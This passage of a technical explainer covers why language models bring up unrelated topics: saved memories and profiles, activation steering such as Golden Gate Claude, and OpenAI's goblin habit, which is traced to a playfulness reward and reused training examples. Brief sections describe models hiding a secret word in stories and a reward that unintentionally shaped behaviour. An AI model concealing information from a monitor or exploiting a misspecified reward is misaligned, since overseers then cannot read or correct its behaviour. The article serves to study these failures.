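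PRISK seems at first to contradict this. Wang and colleagues tested profiles and retrieved memories separately and found that nearly all the harm came from the profile. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 100 with no user information, 99.6 with retrieved memories and 12.0 with a profile. In a sample of the data, a profile lowered the grade by about two points on a five-point scale, while retrieved memories had no significant effect.

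A difference in design probably explains this. PRISK has a component that first checks whether a question needs any memories, so for an arithmetic problem there may be nothing in the prompt to leak. The systems in OP-Bench retrieved memories even when they had little similarity to the question. The worst of them also produced summaries of the user, which are much like profiles. The two studies suggest that a standing description of the user is the riskiest kind of text to add, and that old conversations are fairly safe as long as the software can skip retrieval.

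Hu and colleagues also measured attention, the mechanism in each layer that determines how strongly each earlier token contributes to the token being processed. After adjusting for length, they found that retrieved memories received more than twice as much attention as the user's question. They call this "memory hijacking" and suggest that it may lead directly to over-personalization. The measurement is consistent with that idea but does not prove it, because a model can attend to a passage without the passage having much effect on the answer. A stronger test would be to reduce the attention to memories and check whether the stray mentions disappear.

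### Influence without an instruction

Irrelevant text in a prompt can influence a model's output even without an instruction to use it. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this effect semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* When they asked GPT-4o to complete "He likes yellow. He works as a", it answered "school bus driver". A memory feature might store a fact like "He likes yellow". Memories usually come with some instruction about how to use them, but this result suggests that the instruction may not be the only cause of stray mentions.

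To measure the effect, they compared each completion with one for a control prompt that left out the suspect word, in this case simply "He works as a". They then checked which completion was closer in meaning to "yellow". With $N$ comparisons,

$$\text{Leak-Rate} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is 1 if the completion written with the suspect word is closer, 0 if the control is closer, and ½ for a tie. A model unaffected by the suspect words should score about 50%. The researchers tried 109 prompts on 13 models, and the averages ran from 61% to 86%, depending on the model and on how they measured similarity.

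A Leak-Rate of 75% can occur when only half of the completions leak, because about half of the rest will count as leaks by chance.

One reasonable objection to the test is that readers expect neighbouring sentences to be related, so a yellow bus may be a natural continuation rather than an error. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, notes that such associations can help keep a text coherent, and finds that the measure penalises harmless continuations, such as mentioning a "green house" after a sentence about painting the house green. Some of the original examples are harder to defend. In one, the prompt described a woman who "got cold feet" when it was her turn to speak, and GPT-4o wrote that she stayed at home the next day with a hurt ankle.

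*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, May 2026) avoids part of this objection by giving a writer model a secret word and explicitly telling it not to mention the word or hint at it. The model was then asked for a short story on no particular subject. A second model read two stories written with different secret words and had to say which one went with a given word, so random guessing would be right half the time.

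The secret word never appeared in any of the stories, but the guesser was right 79% of the time for stories by Llama 4, 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the secret was "violin", for example, Sonnet wrote about "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant". The guesser was usually another copy of the writer, but Opus could also match DeepSeek's stories to their secrets 87% of the time, so the clues in the text did not depend on some habit that only copies of the same model share.

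GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly below 50%. The secret affected their stories too, but in a way that misled the guesser. A firmer instruction to avoid every association pushed most of the models' stories so far from the secret that the avoidance became a clue.

The result most relevant to memory features comes from a version that did not ask for secrecy. The prompt said only "Your word is", followed by the word, with no instruction to use or avoid it. The guesser was right at least 97% of the time for four of the five main models and 78% of the time for Opus.

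The effect depends on how much freedom the task allows. Short jokes revealed nothing about the secret word, largely because the models told stock jokes. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. Five-paragraph essays revealed little for every model except Llama 4. Memories are therefore most likely to affect stories, speeches and other open-ended writing. They can do so without being mentioned, as in those stories, where a search for the word "violin" would have found nothing.

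These experiments show that irrelevant text can influence an answer, but they do not measure topic intrusion. The story could have been about anything, so a lighthouse was not out of place in it. The prompt also drew attention to a single word, whereas a saved memory may be one item among dozens.

### Whether larger models leak more

The evidence on model size is contradictory. Three of the studies compared a Llama model with 8 billion weights to one with 70 billion. Holtzman and West detected no leakage from the small model, but the guesser was right 84% of the time for the large one. Pulipaka and colleagues found similar failure rates for both. In PRISK the larger model did slightly better, scoring 45.5 to the smaller model's 40.1 on a scale where 100 means no superfluous references.

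Evidence from other model families on the effect of size is mixed. Leakage in the secret-word test rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 models. In PRISK, the largest of four Qwen3 models resisted irrelevant personalisation best and the smallest worst, but the smaller of the two in between did better than the larger. Smilga tested four Qwen2.5 models on the prompts about yellow and similar concepts, and on a new set about colours. The smallest usually leaked least, but the second-largest often leaked most, partly because it tended to repeat words from the prompt.

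The disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. A model can avoid a stray mention either because it doesn't pick up the irrelevant text or because it recognises that the text is irrelevant. Small models often don't pick it up. Given a sentence about a painted house, Smilga's smallest model continued with a tree in the yard whether the paint was black, green, brown or orange. Larger models pick up more of the prompt, but they may also be better at judging what belongs in an answer. An open-ended story gives them little reason to leave anything out, so their greater sensitivity leads to more stray mentions. A factual question gives them a clear reason to leave irrelevant text out, so better judgement can offset that sensitivity. No study has yet tested this explanation directly.

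### Reducing leakage without losing useful memories

Removing the memory feature would stop memory-driven intrusions completely, so any fix must be judged by how much useful personalisation it preserves. PersistBench can measure this because 100 of its items require the model to use a memory.

Filtering memories reduces leakage, but it also makes models fail more often when they need a memory. Pulipaka and colleagues gave models only the memories whose embeddings were close enough to the question. At the strictest setting, average leakage fell from 50% to zero, but the models failed 97% of the questions that needed a memory, up from 20%. Similarity in meaning is a poor guide to usefulness, because a nut allergy matters to a request for birthday cake ideas even though the two texts may not look similar. Having a language model choose the memories had a milder effect, cutting leakage from 50%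 to 31% while failures to use a helpful memory rose from 19% to 27%.

Another approach is to keep every memory and organise the list better. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, sorted memories under headings such as health, employment and finance before inserting them. They tested three arrangements on seven models:

- Eleven fixed headings lowered leakage by an average of 5.7 percentage points, and failures to use helpful memories rose slightly, from 23.3% to 24.4%.
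- Letting the sorting model add headings of its own, such as "family", lowered leakage by 8.8 points and reduced those failures to 20.7%.
- Dividing the headings into subheadings lowered leakage by only 4.2 points.

The flexible headings improved both measures, which few of these repairs did, but the improvement was modest. DeepSeek V3.2 had one of the largest reductions, and its failure rate on the leakage items only fell from 69% to 55%. Headings help less when a memory belongs to several areas of life or the sorting model files it in the wrong one. The test lists were also short, while a real user may accumulate hundreds of memories.

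The largest improvement without filtering came when Wang and colleagues had models reason, before answering, about whether the profile and memories were necessary. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on irrelevant personalisation rose from 15.6 to 91.0, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 21.5 to 81.0. So the models could often recognise an irrelevant detail when prompted to look for one. But the researchers did not report how the models then did on questions where they needed the profile, and the extra step takes time and computing power.

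Reducing a model's overuse of saved memories may also make it worse at remembering the user. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of checking or condensing memories after retrieval, including reminders and self-criticism. The methods that improved OP-Bench scores most, by up to 20%, tended to reduce performance on a separate memory test, by up to 8.5%. The methods that preserved memory performance improved OP-Bench scores by no more than 6.7%.

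*How to edit Claude's memory* (Bonifacic, 2026) explains that users can also edit or delete individual memories themselves and choose whether Claude's memory includes sensitive topics. *Claude's memory is like the movie "Memento"* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes a friend who wanted memory switched on only for individual projects, to avoid reminders of something written years earlier in a completely different context. This would separate memories more strictly than headings do, because memories from other projects would never enter the prompt.

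Deletion is the most precise fix when the stored fact is wrong or out of date, like the preference for soft food. It helps less when the fact is correct but the software used it in the wrong place. Carrigan could have prevented the confusion between the two books by deleting every trace of the earlier conversation, but that would also have erased the record of a book still in progress.

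## Activation steering and Golden Gate Claude

Golden Gate Claude was a deliberate research demonstration, labelled as such, that Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024. People chose to talk to it by clicking a bridge logo on the Claude website. Anthropic published the method, so the cause of the intrusions is certain. The case shows what an intrusion looks like when the topic is introduced through the model's activations.

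Golden Gate Claude brought up the bridge in response to unrelated requests. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that could not wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Willison recounts in *Golden Gate Claude* that the first name the model suggested for a pet pelican was "Golden Gate", to match the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included instructions to wipe away any fog and pour warm chocolate over a "bridge/brick combination".

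Golden Gate Claude mixed the bridge into its answers, whereas Grok in May 2025 usually answered the question before turning to the unrelated topic. Users of Golden Gate Claude therefore could not avoid the intrusion by ignoring the last paragraph. Anthropic said the bridge came up in replies to most queries, but did not publish the counts needed to calculate an unwarranted mention rate.

### How Anthropic found the bridge feature

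The individual numbers in an activation vector are hard to interpret, because each one helps to represent many concepts and each concept is spread over many numbers. Dictionary learning looks for patterns of numbers that recur across many different texts. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the model behind the demonstration. They trained a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation vector $h$ from a list of features:

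$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(h)$ is how active that feature is in $h$, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training penalised both inaccurate copies and high feature activity, which pushed the network to rebuild each vector from only a few features. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

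This procedure produces unnamed directions, so the researchers named a feature by looking at the texts that activated it most strongly. For one feature, these were almost all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature also responded to descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Greek and Russian, and to photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique published soon afterwards, objected that most text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge, so the feature's name gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues had found that the feature also activated, more weakly, on other bridges and tourist attractions. They argued that this mattered less because the strongest activations most affect what the model writes. Both points can be true if weak activations greatly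 outnumber strong ones.

Examples of this kind show what a feature responds to, but not how it affects the model's output. To test that effect, the researchers held the feature at ten times the highest value they had seen in ordinary text, in conversations where it would normally be inactive. When asked about its physical form, the altered model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Anthropic reports that Claude would normally have said it had no physical form. Anthropic did not publish the strength it used for the public demonstration.

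### Adding a vector and clamping a feature

The simplest form of activation steering adds the same vector to the activations each time:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The vector $h$ is the activation of one token at a chosen layer, and $v$ is the steering vector, which points in the direction of the concept. The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength, and a negative value steers away from the concept. The result, $h'$, replaces $h$ as the input to the remaining layers.

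A steering vector can be a feature direction from a dictionary, but researchers often use a method that takes less compute. They run the model on texts that show the concept and texts that don't, average the activations of each group, and subtract one average from the other.

Templeton and colleagues did something slightly different, which they call clamping. They fixed the feature's activity at a chosen value $c$, however active it already was, and left the rest of the activation vector alone. If $v$ is now the feature's direction and $f(h)$ its current activity, this amounts to

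$$h' = h + \bigl(c - f(h)\bigr)\,v$$

So clamping is also a form of addition, but the amount added depends on the token. If activity is measured in units of the feature's normal maximum and $c = 10$, clamping adds 10 at a token in a pretzel recipe, where the feature is inactive, and 9 at a token in a sentence about the bridge, where the feature is already at its maximum.

That difference is small, but it matters when the goal is to suppress a concept. Clamping the feature to zero changes only text where the feature is active, whereas adding $-v$ to every token also changes the pretzel recipe, which doesn't involve the concept.

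Neither formula includes a test for whether the subject is relevant, so unless someone adds a condition, the software applies the change to every token it processes, even in questions about unrelated subjects such as pretzels. An unconditional line in a system prompt also accompanies every request, but it may have little effect on the response. Steering doesn't depend on how the model interprets an instruction, because the software changes the model's activations directly.

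Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature at every token position, including in the user's question, so the model also processed an altered version of the question. Altering the question isn't necessary to produce an intrusion. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered only the tokens the models generated, and the answers still went off topic.

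### How a small push becomes a frequent mention

An example with invented numbers shows how steering can make a rare word common. Suppose that the word "bridge" has a probability of one in a million at each token of an answer about pretzels. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. If steering raises the log-odds of "bridge" by 8, it multiplies the odds by $e^8$, or about 2,981, and the probability per token rises to about 0.3%. For an answer of 300 tokens, the chance of at least one mention goes from

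$$1 - (1 - 0.000001)^{300} \approx 0.03\%$$

to

$$1 - (1 - 0.00297)^{300} \approx 59\%$$

The word is still unlikely at any particular point, yet most answers now contain it. Other increases in log-odds give very different results:

| Increase in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | Probability per token | At least one mention in 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 55 | 0.005% | 1.6% |
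| 8 | 2,981 | 0.3% | 59% |
| 12 | about 163,000 | 14% | Almost certain |
| 16 | about 8.9 million | 90% | Almost certain |

At a value of 4, few users would notice anything, while at 16 the model would write "bridge" nine times out of ten. Similarly, when Templeton and colleagues clamped features to around 100 times their maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely.

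The calculation assumes that steering has the same effect at every token and that tokens are independent of each other. In a real model, later layers can weaken or strengthen that effect, and one mention of a bridge makes another more likely.

### How steering affects the rest of the answer

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) measured how far the company could turn up a feature before the model became less capable. It tested 29 features related to social bias and political views in Claude 3 Sonnet, at strengths from -20 to 20. For every feature, scores on two knowledge tests held up fairly well between -5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was not one of the 29, but if its usable range was similar and the units were the same, clamping it to ten times its maximum activation would have made the model noticeably worse at other tasks.

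Some features had unexpected effects even within the usable range. A feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. Unlike the name "Golden Gate Bridge", the names of these features were a poor guide to what turning them up would do.

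One reason for such side effects is that feature directions overlap. A dictionary can contain far more features than an activation vector has numbers, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. If $u$ is another feature's direction, with length 1, adding $\alpha v$ changes the activation along $u$ by

$$\alpha\,(u \cdot v)$$

If another feature overlaps with the steered one by 0.05, for example, steering at a strength of 10 moves that other feature by 0.5. Anthropic found features for Alcatraz Island, the 1906 earthquake and the Hitchcock film *Vertigo* close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, so steering strongly towards the bridge probably also steers the model towards these subjects.

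More recent studies have measured side effects across many more behaviours. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including vegan advocacy, narcissism and imitating Marie Curie. Another language model graded the answers for relevance and coherence from 0 to 100. The steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that were told to play the part instead. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

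Those averages make steering look worse than it needs to be because they cover all trials, at strengths from 1 to 20. Relevance and coherence approached zero at the top of that range. Most behaviours were strongest at low or moderate settings, so a carefully chosen strength would avoid much of the damage.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by first finding the range of strengths at which each vector still produced normal text. They then steered each of three models towards about 50 behaviours, such as taking the initiative or giving thorough explanations, and had another model score every answer on 67 behaviours. This gave them a matrix showing how steering each behaviour affected all the others.

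Side effects were common even at these moderate strengths. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale of 1 to 4. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects came from the particular directions and not from disturbing the activations in general.

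The matrix also shows that overlap between directions predicts side effects poorly. For a given pair of directions, the side effects often depended on which one was used for steering, which overlap cannot capture because it is symmetric ($u \cdot v = v \cdot u$). In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made them less thorough. The best measure of similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

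Ong and colleagues had more success with a method that uses only text from the unsteered model to estimate how the later layers will transform a steering vector. For the largest effects it predicted, the method was right about whether a behaviour would become stronger or weaker 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

### Steering compared with prompting

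A system prompt can also make a model bring up a subject, and so far it has done less damage to the rest of the answer than steering. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 ways of making two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, express a chosen concept in their answers to ordinary requests. This task is close to deliberate topic intrusion. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept, whether it addressed the request and how fluent it was. The researchers also ran other tests, such as mathematics and resistance to misuse, for a total of 15 measures.

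These are some of the results for the smaller model on English requests, as changes from its normal scores:

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed one-line prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| A-PSR, a trained steering method | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
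| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

Subtracting average activations, a way to get a steering vector with little compute, did badly on every measure compared with the prompt written for each concept. A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly than that prompt, but lost more than four times as much relevance. When Yang and colleagues combined eleven measures of side effects into one score, no steering method on either model expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without also causing more side effects. That score weights every side effect equally, so a developer who cared about only one of them might reach a different conclusion.

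Both models are small by current standards, so the gap may be different in the largest models. In Anthropic's preliminary 2024 experiments on political questions with Claude 3 Sonnet, prompts and feature steering had comparable side effects, which gives no sign that steering was more precise in a larger model.

### Models that return to the question

Steered models sometimes correct themselves while the steering is still active. McKenzie and colleagues gave five models 38 requests for explanations on subjects such as mathematics and housekeeping, and steered each answer towards an unrelated concrete concept. They scored attempts out of 100 for answering the question without drifting into the other subject. They adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts averaged about 30. Without steering, the models averaged between 88 and 92.

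In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while they amplified a feature for body positions. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then stopped, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The grader gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second attempt still included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

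Recoveries like this were rare. Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of cases, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. No model openly restarted in the 7,892 trials without steering. These figures exclude answers that gradually returned to the subject without an open restart, so the true recovery rate may be higher.

The model can correct itself this way without detecting that someone has altered its activations. When the researchers gave the unsteered model an answer that had already started off topic, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the off-topic text already in the answer, which the model processes like any other text. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track raised the rate of successful restarts in Llama-3.3-70B from 3.8% to 14.8%.

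### Limiting where and how steering acts

The most direct way to reduce side effects is to steer only when the text calls for it. Conditional steering adds a gate to the formula:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,g(h)\,v$$

The gate $g(h)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current activations. At 0 the software applies no push to the token, and at 1 it applies the full push. A gate that opened only for text about bridges would have left the pretzel recipe unchanged. In the worked example, if the gate opened for 3 of the 300 tokens, the chance of a mention would be about 0.9% instead of 59%.

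Developers mostly use such gates to suppress unwanted content. CAST switches steering fully on or off depending on how closely the activations match a chosen direction. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes DSAS, which varies the strength continuously, so text with clear signs of unwanted content gets a strong push and other text gets almost none.

Both methods still change the whole activation vector when the gate opens. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) added a check on each number in the vector. The method changes a number only if it reliably differs between texts with and without the unwanted concept and its current value is more typical of texts with the concept. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, Gemma-3 4B produced it 6.52% of the time without steering. With a fixed limit on how much general ability the model could lose, DSAS reduced this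 to 3.52%, and adding the new check reduced it to 0.48%.

Their other experiment is closer to topic intrusion. They tried to stop the same model from mentioning seven everyday concepts, including football, babies and churches. CAST cut mentions only to 65% of their usual level, and CAST with the extra check only to 49%. A measure of the model's general knowledge barely changed, falling from 0.586 to 0.582.

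A gate is only as accurate as its detector. It may open on unrelated text, which is the same problem as a model misapplying a condition in its system prompt, or it may stay closed when it should open and let the unwanted content through.

A different approach is to choose a less harmful way of moving the activations. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the damage from a change as

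$$D = (h' - h)^\top \Sigma\,(h' - h)$$

where $\Sigma$ is a matrix calculated from the model's activations on ordinary text. It makes a change more costly when it lies along directions that the model uses heavily. Their method, COAST, considers all the vectors of the original length that point towards the target concept to a required degree, and picks the one with the smallest $D$.

In one of their models, accuracy on six benchmarks fell steadily as $D$ rose, with correlations stronger than -0.9, so the formula seems to capture something that matters. COAST kept accuracy up to 20% higher than plain vector addition when steering was equally successful, and added 0.9% to 4% overhead to running the model. But the researchers did not measure success by whether the model raised a particular subject, so the benefit for topic intrusion could be larger or smaller.

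### Whether steering has caused an accident

Activation steering is not known to have caused any public accident, although Riedl raised it as a possible cause of Grok's South Africa replies before xAI blamed the prompt.

Steering could cause topic intrusion by accident only if a company were steering a live product for some other reason. Work by Ong and colleagues suggests that a vector added to make answers shorter, for example, would also change other behaviors, and that the company might not expect all of these changes. But they measured ways of answering, such as thoroughness and initiative, and did not test whether a vector for one of these could make a model keep bringing up an unrelated subject.

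If that happened, the company could confirm the cause by switching the vector off and asking the same questions again, or by comparing the model's activations with and without the vector.

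## Rewards in training: the goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI unintentionally trained its models to talk about goblins. The habit was in the weights, so there was no line of text or steering vector that engineers could simply remove. OpenAI published its diagnosis on 29 April 2026, after two investigations a few months apart.

### How OpenAI narrowed down the source

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. In this first investigation, OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

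After those rises, the rates were 2.75 and 1.52 times their earlier levels, which OpenAI did not publish. A rise of 175% could mean that a word went from 4 answers in 100,000 to 11, which hardly any user would notice. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

The increase that came with GPT-5.4 in March 2026 was easier to notice. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, on the forum Hacker News, a user called pants2 quoted three mentions of goblins from four messages in a single chat, including "hiding exclusions like little goblins" and "But here's the important goblin". The user estimated that the word came up in more than half of conversations.

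OpenAI looked again and found that the creatures were especially common among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a ChatGPT setting that changes the style of answers through a system prompt. The prompt described a "playful and wise AI mentor" and said that the world's "strangeness must be acknowledged, analyzed, and enjoyed". The parts that OpenAI published do not mention any creature. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. If $R$ is the number of responses and $G$ the number of mentions, the rate under Nerdy divided by the rate everywhere else is

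$$\frac{0.667\,G \,/\, 0.025\,R}{0.333\,G \,/\, 0.975\,R} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

So Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses. Some of that gap may come from the users, since people who choose a nerdy chatbot may well ask more questions about fantasy games. But their questions would have to be very different to produce a factor of 78.

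A broad internet trend could have made goblins appear unevenly across ChatGPT, although OpenAI argued that such a trend would have spread more evenly. If a model has learned from online writing that goblins belong in jokey prose, a prompt that demands jokey prose will bring them out, even if nothing is wrong with the rewards. To tell whether the trend or the rewards were responsible, OpenAI had to look at the training itself.

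### The reward audit

One of the reward signals used to score the model's rollouts during reinforcement learning was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. With help from Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI compared how the rewards had scored rollouts containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and rollouts for the same task that contained neither, and the Nerdy reward stood out immediately.

OpenAI did not publish a formula, but a natural way to measure the difference in a dataset $d$, meaning a collection of training tasks, is

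$$\Delta_d = \frac{1}{|d|}\sum_{t \in d}\left(\bar r_t^{\,\text{with}} - \bar r_t^{\,\text{without}}\right)$$

Here $\bar r_t^{\,\text{with}}$ is the average reward for answers to task $t$ that contain a creature word, and $\bar r_t^{\,\text{without}}$ is the average for those that don't. A positive $\Delta_d$ means answers with creature words scored higher. OpenAI reported a positive difference for the Nerdy reward in 76.2% of the datasets.

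Comparing answers to the same task controls for the possibility that tasks about fantasy might attract both goblins and high scores. Chance is also a poor explanation. OpenAI did not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with a positive difference in 16 of them. If each dataset were an independent coin flip, 16 or more of 21 would be positive only about 1.3% of the time, and the same percentage of a larger number would be even less likely. This calculation slightly overstates the evidence against chance, because OpenAI singled out this reward after seeing that it stood out, and the most extreme of several signals will always look somewhat unusual.

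The percentage does not measure how much higher the scores were, because a dataset with a tiny difference counts the same as one with a large difference.

A bigger problem is that answers with goblins in them probably also contain more jokes, more metaphors and a looser style. A reward for playfulness would give them higher scores even if the word "goblin" added nothing. One could test the word's effect by replacing only "goblin" with "bug" in a rollout and scoring both versions, but OpenAI did not report such a test. Its conclusion that it had "unknowingly" given high rewards for "metaphors with creatures" could be true whether the reward favoured the word or the playful style. Since the model also overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, the reward more likely favoured a type of metaphor than one particular word.

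Which reading is right hardly affects the explanation of why goblins multiplied, because reinforcement learning usually raises the probability of a high-scoring answer as a whole. A goblin that happens to accompany a good joke therefore becomes more likely along with the joke. The choice of reading matters more for what happens once the goblins are gone. The blogger Bogdanovici expects the model to develop some other stylistic marker in their place.

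### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

The audit explained why goblin mentions increased under the Nerdy prompt, but not the third of all mentions that occurred without it, where OpenAI had never applied the Nerdy reward. To test whether the habit was transferring, OpenAI tracked mention rates during training in samples with and without the prompt. It found that as mentions rose with the prompt, they rose "by nearly the same relative proportion" without it.

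The word "relative" is important here. The rates below are invented, but they fit the factor of 78:

| | With the Nerdy prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mention rate before training | 1.56% | 0.02% |
| Mention rate after training | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| Relative rise | Fivefold | Fivefold |
| Absolute rise | 6.24 percentage points | 0.08 percentage points |

Out of a million responses, 25,000 would be Nerdy and 975,000 would not. At the later rates, with one goblin per affected response, there would be 1,950 mentions under Nerdy and 975 elsewhere, so Nerdy would account for two-thirds of the total, as OpenAI reported. Nerdy users would see a goblin in about one answer in 13, and everybody else in one answer in 1,000. Most people would not have noticed anything wrong, even though training had multiplied both rates by the same factor.

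The rate of goblin mentions rose by the same proportion with and without the prompt asking for a nerd. If the model had learned to mention goblins only when given that prompt, the rate without it would have stayed flat. For a rare word, multiplying the rate by five adds about the same amount to its log-odds whatever the starting rate, so training seems to have caused a single shift in log-odds that applied with or without the prompt.

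But something else in the same training run could have raised both rates, such as another reward or a batch of example answers full of goblins. OpenAI could check this by repeating the run without the Nerdy reward and seeing whether goblins still became more common in ordinary samples. That is expensive for a large model, and OpenAI did not report doing it. The company rightly says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

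The best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt comes from GPT-5.5. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March and never offered it with GPT-5.5, yet goblins were more common in that model than in GPT-5.4, even leaving out the Nerdy responses. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

### The feedback loop

OpenAI's explanation for the growth from one model to the next is a loop with five steps:

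1. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive tic, such as a goblin.
3. Training makes such answers more likely, so the tic appears in more rollouts.
4. Developers reuse rollouts as example answers for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns to reproduce those examples, including the tic, and generates it even more readily.

In the fourth step, the habit can lose its connection to the original prompt. A reward applies only under the conditions developers set, but an example answer can be reused outside them. If someone trains the model on a goblin joke without the Nerdy prompt attached, the model learns to make that joke for everyone. OpenAI did not say whether this happened to its examples.

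The fourth step also lets a small preference compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one answer in 10,000 contains a goblin, and that each round of training keeps 60% of the answers with a goblin and 50% of the others. Each round then multiplies the odds of a goblin by $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$, and after $n$ rounds

$$\text{odds}_n = 1.2^{\,n} \times \text{odds}_0$$

Ten rounds multiply the odds by about 6.2. If that were the end of it, nobody would care, because the rate would still be below one in a thousand. But suppose that every new model learns from the answers of the one before and then goes through ten rounds of its own:

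| Model generation | Each model learns from the last | Each model starts afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 0.38% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 13% | 0.06% |

The preference is the same in both columns. The growth in the middle column comes entirely from passing the habit on.

Real training sets also include data from other sources, which slows this growth. If only a tenth of the examples came from the previous model, and the rest mentioned goblins at the original rate, the rate in this example would level off at about 15 times the original, or 0.15%. Mentions keep multiplying in this kind of loop only when the preference is strong enough, or the reuse heavy enough, to outweigh the dilution.

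The evidence for the loop is inconclusive. OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found "many datapoints" containing goblins and gremlins, but did not say how many. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed, in a laboratory reproduction with small open models, that supervised examples alone can teach a model to use the word "goblin". But GPT-5.5 may also have gone through reinforcement learning with the faulty reward still in place, so the rise in that model could have come from the reward, the examples or both.

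Bogdanovici complains that OpenAI left out this breakdown, along with absolute rates, confidence intervals and the types of task involved. Bogdanovici also suggests that users may also have contributed by picking up the model's vocabulary and typing it back in. The complaints are fair, because OpenAI has shown that the parts of the loop were present but has not measured how much each one contributed.

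### Doubts about where the goblins began

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly after GPT-5.1, but acknowledged that it "may have started earlier" and linked to a Reddit discussion about the names ChatGPT gives people. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a blog post based on the writer's own chat history, provides more detailed evidence. In that history, "gremlin" first appears on 23 November 2024, in a conversation with GPT-4o, and "goblin" on 27 March 2025, probably with the same model. Gremlins came up often that March and April, more than six months before GPT-5.1.

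This record comes from one person who likes to chat casually, so it is weak evidence of how common the words were overall, but it does show that GPT-5.1 did not introduce them. OpenAI's diagnosis could still be right, because reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already generates. The model had to mention goblins sometimes before a reward could make them more common.

Ace Linguist suspects that those came from Tumblr, where users have long called themselves gremlins and goblins, and Reddit, where the usage spread. OpenAI made a deal for Reddit's content in 2024 and reportedly another with Tumblr's parent company. Ace Linguist could not establish whether the data arrived in time to affect the models, and calls the link a guess. An origin in online writing would fit the blogger's observation that the creatures turn up in casual conversation but never when the blogger addresses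 Codex in an authoritative voice.

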